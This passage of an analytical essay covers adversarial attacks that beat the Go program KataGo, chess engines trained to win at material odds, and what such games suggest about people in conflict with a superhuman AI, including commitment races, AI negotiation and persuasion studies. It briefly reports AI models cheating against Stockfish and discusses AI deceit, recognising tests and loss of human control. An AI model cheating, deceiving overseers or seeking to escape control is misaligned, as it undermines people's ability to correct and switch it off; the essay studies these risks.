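| Wu's training positions, May 2024 | Circular trap | 4,096 | 75% |
| | Circular trap | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | The ninth round's attacker | 4,096 | 59% |
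| | The ninth round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| | A separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| | The same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Circular trap | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo could normally capture one stone in return, but the attacker has arranged the board so that the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. This brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life.

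The vision transformer result is weaker evidence about unequal computing power, because that program had received relatively little training and its attacker had used more than four times as much computation, most of it in earlier training against KataGo. The result suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is the likely cause, though they don't rule out that a much larger transformer would do better.

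The patches worked well against the attacks they targeted. In February 2024, Wu added positions from two of the new attackers to KataGo's training. By May, the circular-trap attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to 0%. The next attacker, which was trained further from an earlier one, then won 75% of its games against the patched network. Its extra training used less than 1% as much computing as training the patched network, or 9% counting all its earlier training.

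Patching a known attack also takes relatively little computing. In the nine-round arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. But a defender who waits for each attack loses some games before the patch is ready, and the patches worked poorly against new versions of the trap. When the attackers changed the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it, KataGo lost again, whereas a person who understands how to defend against one version can defend against them all.

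The arms race made attacks harder at high search, since the separately trained attacker in the table won almost no games when the program searched 4,096 positions. It is hard to know how much that failure shows, because the original attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor) before it suddenly found a strategy that worked. The defence also made the program weaker in ordinary play. The original KataGo network, which had no defence, won 66% of its games against the arms-race version when both searched 4,096 positions.

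Developers could train against many more attacks if finding them took less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that searches, without training an attacker, for situations a program handles badly. It is meant to work on many kinds of program, but it is unclear whether it would find anything like the circular trap in Go.

### Why strength against most opponents is not enough

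Go and chess ratings give each player one number, on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. With this attacker, the results form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. The attacker won every game against KataGo's strongest network when KataGo played without search, but did poorly against one of its earliest and weakest networks. Earlier researchers had argued that such loops become rarer in games like Go as players improve, but Wang and colleagues found one at a level of play above any human's.

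KataGo is also very far from equilibrium play. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and each player takes each colour equally often, two perfect players would average 0. An attacker that wins 97.3% of its games averages about 0.95, so KataGo's exploitability when it searches 4,096 positions per move is at least about 0.95, compared with 1 for a program that resigns every game.

KataGo loses to far weaker attackers because it makes mistakes that it never learned to avoid, not because it is predictable. Go involves no chance and no hidden information, so one side can always win with a fixed strategy, even if the opponent knows that strategy in advance. A perfect Go player would therefore not need to randomize, unlike a player of matching pennies or poker.

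Training by self-play can leave such mistakes in place. Idealized versions of self-play provably approach an equilibrium, but KataGo learned from the positions its own games happened to reach. Its opponent was always a copy with the same weakness, which would rarely build a ring or attack one effectively. Counterfactual regret minimization, which the poker programs used, is hard to scale to a game as large as Go. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer methods, such as training against a varied population of opponents, may be more robust.

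### A million free games

Unlike most weaker players, the attacker could lose hundreds of thousands of practice games without penalty, against an opponent that never learned from them. It could also query KataGo's network about any position. This was an extreme case of learning a fixed opponent's behaviour through repeated play. A player who staked money on every game would have run out long before finding the trap, and an opponent that kept learning might have fixed the weakness in the meantime. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences in which the program changes while attackers are still probing it.

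Many programs stay fixed after release, and anyone with a copy can practise against them in private. Keeping a program secret helps only partly, because the attack also works on programs the attacker has never played. With no further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, at settings where even the best human players almost never win. The human expert did far better against unfamiliar programs because he understood how the trap worked and could adjust it during play.

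## Chess engines that give weaker players a material advantage

Some chess engines now start the game without a knight, a rook or even the queen, and recover by steering their human opponents into errors. This is similar to the Go experiments, in which a weak attacker beat a strong program by steering it into a mistake it had never learned to avoid.

Chess players call a material handicap "odds". Computers have outplayed the best people on equal terms for decades, so ordinary games no longer show how large the gap is. One measure of the gap is the handicap at which an engine and a person each score half the points.

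### Ratings and material

In the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points a game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A 200-point lead gives an average of about 0.76. Strong amateurs are rated around 2000, grandmasters usually reach 2500, and the world's best are around 2800.

The Elo formula can also estimate a player's rating from their score. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that an engine playing without a rook scored 22 points in 31 games against people with an average rating of 2166. That score of 71% corresponds to a lead of 155 points, which gives the engine a performance rating of 2321. With so few games, luck could account for 100 points or more in either direction.

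Ratings from different organisations are not comparable. When an engine gave up its queen for a knight in 2026, its developers calculated its performance rating as 2582 on the blitz scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. The same games gave ratings of 2860 on the website Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com.

*The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) values a knight at 3 points, a rook at 4.6 and a queen at 9, and estimates that each point changes the result by about 70 Elo. Giving a rook instead of a knight therefore lowers the engine's performance by about 110 Elo. The rule only works for comparing one handicap with another, because an engine that breaks even with a grandmaster at knight odds is stronger in an ordinary game by far more than the 210 Elo that three points would imply.

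### Why perfect play is a poor guide from a lost position

An engine that starts a knight or more down is almost certainly lost against perfect play, although nobody has proved it. If so, all its moves have the same value against a perfect opponent, and equilibrium play doesn't favor any of them. The choice can still matter against an imperfect opponent. Suppose the engine has two moves. Any sensible reply to the first wins for the opponent, but only one reply to the second does, and a strong player finds it 60% of the time. If every other reply lets the engine win, the second move scores 0.4 on average against that player and the first scores 0.

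*GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (Brunetti, 2024) includes a forum discussion of whether giving up a rook was better than moving the king when the opponent could force checkmate after either move. Since both moves lose against perfect play, the choice has to depend on something else, such as how hard the win is for the opponent to find.

An engine in a lost position can gamble without the risk that exploitative play carries in poker, because it was already due to lose. The risk returns once the human opponent has given back the advantage. The engine used in Jerusalem has since been changed to search more deeply when its position is no longer objectively lost.

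### Contempt and specially trained networks

Most of these results come from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela's first tool for giving odds was a contempt setting, which sets the engine to play against a weaker opponent. Sadler's *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* compares this to asking for the best winning chances against someone rated 400 points lower.

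Leela predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss from each position. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes a version that adjusts these predictions to the rating gap, and suggests a gap of 250 points for knight odds. Other engines' contempt settings work differently because those engines do not naturally produce such predictions (Naphthalin, *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt*, 2024).

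Contempt worked less well at larger handicaps. Leela's network had learned from normal games, and when its bishops were missing it played as if they were still on the board. The developers therefore trained new networks for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training a network on knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitates strong human play. The network learned which positions cause such an opponent trouble, so it needed less search to find them. For queen odds, according to the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, the training opponent simulates a master instead of a grandmaster.

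### Searching further without expecting perfect replies

Leela chooses a move by going through a tree of possible continuations thousands of times, adding one position, or "node", on each pass. It gradually concentrates on the replies that have turned out best for the opponent, so a longer search prepares for a stronger opponent. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, shows that at queen odds this eventually makes the engine worse. The table gives its win percentage against a fixed opponent:

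| Nodes searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Search-contempt changes only how the engine treats the opponent's moves. Suppose the visit limit is ten. When the opponent is to move, the first ten visits proceed as usual, with perhaps six going to a natural move that falls into a trap and four to the correct reply. After that, the search picks between the two at random in the ratio of six to four, even if it later finds that the correct reply wins easily for the opponent. If the trap wins the game for Leela and the correct reply loses it, the position keeps a value of about 0.6, whereas an ordinary search would push it towards 0.

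The engine still searches its own moves in full, so more computation improves its play without making the opponent it models play perfectly. Joshi reports that the change improved the Leela odds programs by about 150 Elo against people online.

### Results from 2007 to 2026

Joel Benjamin, a former US champion who advised IBM on its Deep Blue computer, played several of the early handicap matches. According to Kaufman's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2024), he played the engine Rybka in 2007, with an extra pawn in eight games. In eight others he had the white pieces and draw odds, so a draw counted as a win for him. Around 2016 he played Komodo at various odds. A later version, Komodo Dragon, played three matches against grandmasters in which it started without one of its knights, and it won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10.

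The table shows some of Leela's results since then. A clock setting of 3'+2" gives each player three minutes for the game plus two seconds a move.

| Date | Handicap | Opponent | Clock | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Knight | David Navara | Mostly 3'+2" | 10 | 30% |
| 2024 | Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15'+10" | 18 | 83% |
| December 2024 | Knight | Awonder Liang | Mostly 3'+2" | 14 | 68% |
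| January 2025 | Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60'+30" | 8 | 44% |
| January 2025 | Knight | Fabiano Caruana | 3'+2" | 9 | 94% |
| Spring 2025 | Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3'+2" | 16 | 88% |
| Mid-2025 | Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3'+2" | 14 | 68% |
| November 2025 | Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90'+30" | 31 | 71% |
| Early 2026 | Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3'+1" | 34 | 41% |

Navara played the version that relied on contempt alone. The specially trained networks arrived later that year. Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, so Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the difference between their results to these networks.

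Most of these figures come from people who work on the engine, but outside sources confirm the most striking ones. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reported that Nakamura lost 14–2 when he was ranked second in the world. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* quotes a comment that other top-50 players had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public challenge in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. The challenge offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. Grandmasters and international masters, the next title down, played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move, before Xiong won the prize with 20 points to Leela's 14. He had lost overall on his first day.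 The runner-up scored 25 points to Leela's 32, and beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average.

### How much the clock matters

Benjamin beat Leela in January 2025 with an hour for each game, winning two, losing one and drawing five. A day later Caruana, then the world number two, lost 8.5–0.5 with three minutes, as Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the odds programs, reported in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Benjamin's rating was 2473, more than 300 points below Caruana's, but the extra thinking time more than made up for the difference. Leela used only about 1 to 1.5 seconds a move against Benjamin, so the slower clock benefited only him.

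The Jerusalem event allows a rougher comparison of time controls at rook odds. In blitz games, mostly with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50, for a performance rating of 2909. In Jerusalem, where the players had 90 minutes each, its performance rating was 2321. The Leela Chess Zero project concludes that the slower clock was worth about 600 Elo to the human players, compared with the usual estimate of about 500 in games without odds.

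The two groups also differed in strength, which explains part of the gap. Leela is configured for an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given handicap, so it allows early draws by repetition if the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept these draws, while stronger ones play on and often lose. Against only the titled players in Jerusalem, Leela performed at 2417, which would reduce the gap to about 490.

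With even less time, players can lose to an engine that starts without a queen. In games with one minute each and no added time, Leela won 338, drew 50 and lost 58 against opponents with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000, a lead of 256 Elo. Kaufman said that even the best players need an extra second per move, or another minute at the start, to finish ahead.

According to Leela Chess Zero's estimates, a player in a slow game needs a rating of about 2400 to break even at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. The knight-odds estimate is based on very few games. Benjamin's match implies a performance rating of only about 2430 for Leela, although the engine has improved since. The Jerusalem event included just two knight-odds games, and Leela won both.

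Leela Chess Zero reports that players in the slow games usually lost winning positions to deep complications, not obvious blunders. It also reports that nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure. This is partly true by definition, since accuracy drops whenever a player gives back some of an advantage. But players lost with accuracies as high as 92%, so a few small errors were enough to lose the advantage of an extra rook.

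### Models that predict human moves

An engine that imitates people can be used as a training opponent and to measure how predictable their moves are. The best-known example is Maia, which Reid McIlroy-Young, Ashton Anderson and colleagues introduced in 2020. They trained a separate neural network on Lichess games at each of several rating levels. Each network predicts the moves of players at its level and is right about half the time. Maia-2, from 2024, covers the different levels with a single network.

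Maia's programs also play against people on Lichess, where they make human-like mistakes. Maia plays the move a person would probably choose, whereas an odds engine such as Leela uses prediction to look for positions in which a person will probably choose wrongly.

Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that giving odds to a person rated 2500 produces much the same results as giving them to a human-like program of equal strength, so such programs seem to be good substitutes for people in odds chess. He also disputes a forum member's suggestion that the odds programs' style would work less well against other engines. He argues that avoiding even exchanges helps against any opponent, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. Some of Leela's success therefore comes from sound handicap strategy and would persist against opponents that don't make human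 errors.

### What the handicap does and does not measure

These results measure how much material a person needs, at a particular time control, against an engine prepared for that handicap. The rules are fixed, both sides see the whole board, and the developers could train and tune the engine on as many games as they liked. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, the odds programs had played more than a million games on Lichess by December 2025. Leela therefore starts each game with a good model of the errors that players of a certain strength make.

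The Leela odds engine does not learn about the particular person it is playing. In *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way*, a forum member relays a comment attributed to Kaufman that the engine ignores the remaining time and the opponent's rating, and assumes a fixed level of opponent for each handicap. The comment suggests that using both might make the engine stronger, so the results may underestimate what an engine that used them could do with the same material.

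People can also study the engine. In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, Blass reports that he stopped playing the queen-odds program partly because it was too easy to prepare against. He had learned the first seven moves of his last game from earlier games. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes its author's win with a prepared 250-year-old opening.

Another method is to block the position and wait. In the thread about Nakamura's matches, an amateur with a Lichess rating of 2082 reports playing 14 games at rook odds, with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. He closed the centre with pawns and, in one game, spent about a hundred moves moving his king back and forth between two squares. He drew five games and lost nine.

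## What carries over to people facing a superhuman AI

Chess programs that beat every person have become a common example in arguments about whether people could win a conflict with a far more capable AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building such an AI with present methods would kill everyone, use the example on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the site's *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a person would have to be at least as good at chess as the engine Stockfish to predict its moves, but anyone can predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect that as an AI acting in the wider world becomes more capable, its individual steps become harder to predict, while its success in reaching its goal becomes easier to predict.

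A footnote on the site explains that the rules of chess determine the result of every possible sequence of moves, but nobody can work out all the consequences. When a stronger player makes a surprising move, the weaker player learns that she has missed something in the position and should lower her estimate of her chances.

This is a fair account of chess, but it doesn't follow from Stockfish's computing power alone. The same computing power gives no advantage in matching pennies against a player who flips a coin. The prediction also relies on facts about Stockfish that may not hold for an AI in conflict with people. People know that Stockfish aims for checkmate, and it has beaten them in many games that began with equal material.

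*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that an engine can dominate without being perfect. Stockfish sometimes overvalues extra material in drawn positions, yet it still beats any human. Even many people working together may not beat a strong engine. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* very confidently predicts that the program AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, choosing one move a day together, won a single one. Nobody has tried this. A beginner-level program did beat KataGo at Go by exploiting a hidden flaw, but finding the flaw took about a million practice games, which people in a real conflict would not get.

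### How much an extra queen is worth

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tests a version of the analogy from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought it pointless to discuss the details because the amateur cannot expect to win. The blogger has an estimated rating of about 1100, which implies one chance in 1.3 million against Stockfish on equal terms. With handicaps, the results were very different:

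| Stockfish starts without | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| A queen | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | About half the games won |
| A rook | First win after about 50 games |
| A knight | Lost every game |

The winning method was to avoid large blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. At queen odds, the blogger starts with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. After both sides exchange their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

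Titotal would have needed a larger advantage to beat an engine prepared for odds games. Stockfish plays as if its opponent will reply well, whereas the Leela networks trained for odds games have beaten far stronger players than titotal in one-minute games while playing without a queen. An AI that had prepared for its disadvantage might therefore overcome a larger one.

The blogger does not claim to know what the equivalent of a queen would be in a real conflict. Secret information, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side, but people might have all the world's armies, and the AI might still depend on people for electricity and servers. A reader replied that people's advantages help only if they discover the AI's intentions early, and that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence. In odds chess, both players know from the first move that they are opponents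 and that a queen is missing. The reader's objection seems central, because people can't use a material advantage in a conflict they haven't noticed.

### Where extra skill stops paying

Other critics doubt that skill matters as much outside games. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, written in the era of GPT-3, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many fields. But they argue that an AI planning for the long term would face people with powerful AI tools of their own. They compare a company that has a human chief executive and AI engineers with a competitor run entirely by AI, and expect the second to have little advantage because the world is too chaotic for anyone, however clever, to predict far ahead.

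Among Swedish men who took army tests, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors scored about 1.2 above. The executives earned 1.9 million kronor a year and the doctors 640,000. This suggests that firms pay their leaders for more than the abilities the tests measure. But the figures cover only differences between people, so they are weak evidence about an AI whose abilities lie far outside the human range.

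A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to titotal's *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, argues that under great uncertainty, an intelligence advantage helps on average over a long time but may not matter in a single contest. In poker, for example, a player with the edge that professionals aim for has only a 54% chance of being ahead after 100 hands, and needs about 40,000 hands to raise that to 98%. However, a stronger player who can choose when to fight may wait until the odds are much better.

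There may also be a limit to how good any player can get. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvement is marginal. The program Cepheus has reached that point in two-player poker with fixed bets, since even a perfect opponent would win almost nothing from it. Human chess players had not reached it after centuries of study. By titotal's figures, the best of them is rated 2853 and the chess program Stockfish 3549. Nobody has measured how close people are to the limit in business or war.

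Hidden information is a weaker defence than it may appear. Mind Matters (2021) relays a *Quanta Magazine* article in which the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls games "a very, very unusual thing", and which notes that chess and Go players can always see all the pieces. Poker players can't see each other's cards. Libratus still beat four professionals at poker, although the hidden cards meant its advantage took longer to show.

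### Committing before the other side does

The automaton that blackmailed an unlimited opponent suggests that a predictable person could gain from an AI's ability to predict her. But the AI can use the same reasoning and commit first.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such agents do not care, for example, whether someone's malice produced the options they now face. They want to make commitments as early as possible, and commitments made too early can end in disaster. In the forum version of the post, he suggests that building an AI with human-level general abilities and letting it modify itself may create a commitment race.

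In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly locks her steering wheel gets a payoff of 4, because the other driver's best response is to swerve and take 1. Each driver therefore wants to lock the wheel before finding out whether the other has. If both do, they crash and get 0. Computing power does not solve this problem and may make it worse, because a driver who predicts the other's choice before making his own may learn that she has already committed, and then his best response is to swerve.

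One remedy is to make commitment unprofitable. Suppose the other driver is known to go straight 30% of the time against anyone who has locked the wheel, and to swerve otherwise. Locking then earns 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average, less than the 3 each driver gets if both swerve. Any rate of going straight above 25% makes locking unprofitable. But the policy is itself a commitment, and if someone locks the wheel anyway, it lowers the driver's average payoff by 0.3 compared with always swerving.

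Yudkowsky is more confident than Kokotajlo that a good solution exists. A capable AI might see the danger and avoid it, but skill at tasks with no opponent doesn't prove that it would. Another proposal is a mandatory delay before any commitment becomes binding, during which each side can withdraw after seeing what the others have done. The delay could start a new race to commit last.

People are poorly placed to win such a race because they are known to change their minds, whereas an AI might be able to show its code. In the extortion experiments described earlier, people who knew they faced a computer in a long game mostly gave in to its terms. A person could bind herself through a contract or a simple machine, but this works only if the AI understands the commitment and does not refuse on principle to yield to it.

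### Known payoffs, and bargaining between unequal agents

Most of the theory assumes that both players know the payoff table. A person who only wants to secure the value of a zero-sum game needs to know only her own payoffs, because her opponent's are the reverse. To choose a good strategy to commit to before the AI moves, she must also know what the AI values, which is much harder to find out for a general-purpose system than for a chess engine.

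In bargaining, each side's payoffs are partly private, and a weak negotiator may give them away. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models haggle over real products. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and the buyer's agent had a budget. The table compares deals in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, with deals in which one side had a weaker model:

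| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from the list price | Change in average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

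A weak seller lost much more than a weak buyer. The last column understates the harm to sellers because it shows the fall in sale price, and profit fell by a larger percentage. The comparison covers only 39 cases that all seven pairings completed. Their average price is about $1.4 million, so the last column mostly reflects houses.

Some of the losses came from mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to pay more than its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Many buyer agents told the seller their budget, although they had been instructed to keep it private unless necessary. Sellers then sometimes asked for more than the list price, and the buyers accepted. In a separate test with six Qwen models of different sizes, Zhu and colleagues found that larger models got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

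Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a trial with real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100, let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The employees did not know that the models differed.

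For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable given the mean price of about $20. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each than those represented by Haiku.

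People represented by the weaker model hardly noticed their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run. Random choices would produce a split at least that favourable to Opus about one time in six. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to the outcome, so people could not make up for a weaker model that way.

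Anthropic tested its own models on its own staff, in a friendly market with small sums, and calls the trial a pilot. Professional buyers and sellers might watch prices more closely. But a person who can't tell that her agent is losing has no reason to replace it, and in this trial people failed to notice even with the results of all four runs in front of them.

### Fixed moves, repetition and a stable opponent

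A chess engine can choose only among legal moves, but general-purpose AI systems may break the rules. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports on AI models that cheated when researchers had them play Stockfish. People also have options that chess players lack. As long as they can choose the game, they can refuse to play, as Alice did when she walked away from the investment company, or insist on a game in which an AI's advantage matters less.

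Many of the results also hold only in long games. The player who searched for a secret password needed up to a million rounds, and an optimizer who exploits a learner needs time to build up the learner's false expectations. One person may deal with an AI only a few times, but the AI may practise on others first. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). What a system learns about people in general would carry over to someone it has never met, much as the odds networks in chess learned from human-like play. People get no practice rounds if the conflict is a single event that they cannot survive losing.

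People learn, and developers replace their models every few months, which gives both sides some protection from an opponent who has studied them. A released model that nobody updates lacks this protection, as the Go attacks showed.

Practice against a stronger opponent doesn't always help. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 elite debaters a coaching tool after an AI had out-persuaded them. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 percentage point, a statistically insignificant gain. The debaters had no working strategy to copy, whereas the Go expert who learned to beat KataGo had studied one.

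### Private randomness

This assumption holds better than most, because a person can still flip a coin where an AI can't see it. But in a real conflict nobody may be able to calculate the right probabilities, and people rarely make important decisions by flipping a coin. Doing so also doesn't help in games like chess and Go, and it can do harm where the other side has to trust the person flipping the coin, as it did for Bob and his robot.

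### Talking the other player round

In the theory, a player can predict, reward or punish an opponent's choice, but can't persuade her to want something else. Critics of the chess analogy thought extra intelligence would add little to persuasion, which Barak and Edelman compared to trying to convince a dog to part with a bone. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides that draw on a paper with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan argues that most tasks are not like chess. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to that paper, counts the paper's predictions about persuasion and forecasting among those that evidence has already contradicted or soon will.

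The experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues are the strongest test so far. British participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table gives the average change in percentage points, compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic:

| Human persuaders | Change they achieved | AI's lead over them |
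|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, four of whom were world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had a larger estimated effect than the AI.

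The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The time available also mattered a great deal in odds chess.

In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

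The effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on a new decision to give. An AI might therefore have to keep talking to people to change their minds lastingly, though not if it needed only a single decision from them.

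The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers with at most £1 at stake, so the results do not show that an AI could talk someone into a disastrous choice. They do show that listeners judged honesty poorly, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the other party had lied. Choosing at random protects a player from being predicted, but not from an opponent who convinces her that she doesn't need to randomize.

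### Tampering with the other player

The theory also assumes that neither player can change how the other works. At present, people have most of this power. Developers can copy a model, run it in a sandbox, retrain it or switch it off, and no AI can do the same to a person. In the simulation games, people would therefore be the simulators, as long as the AI could not recognize the test.

An AI could gain some of this power without touching anyone's brain. A weaker player who relies on a computer to find her strategy, draw her random numbers or report her opponent's moves is only as safe as that computer. Titotal lists electricity and servers among human advantages. Controlling them also gives people access to the AI, which they would lose if they handed that control to AI systems.
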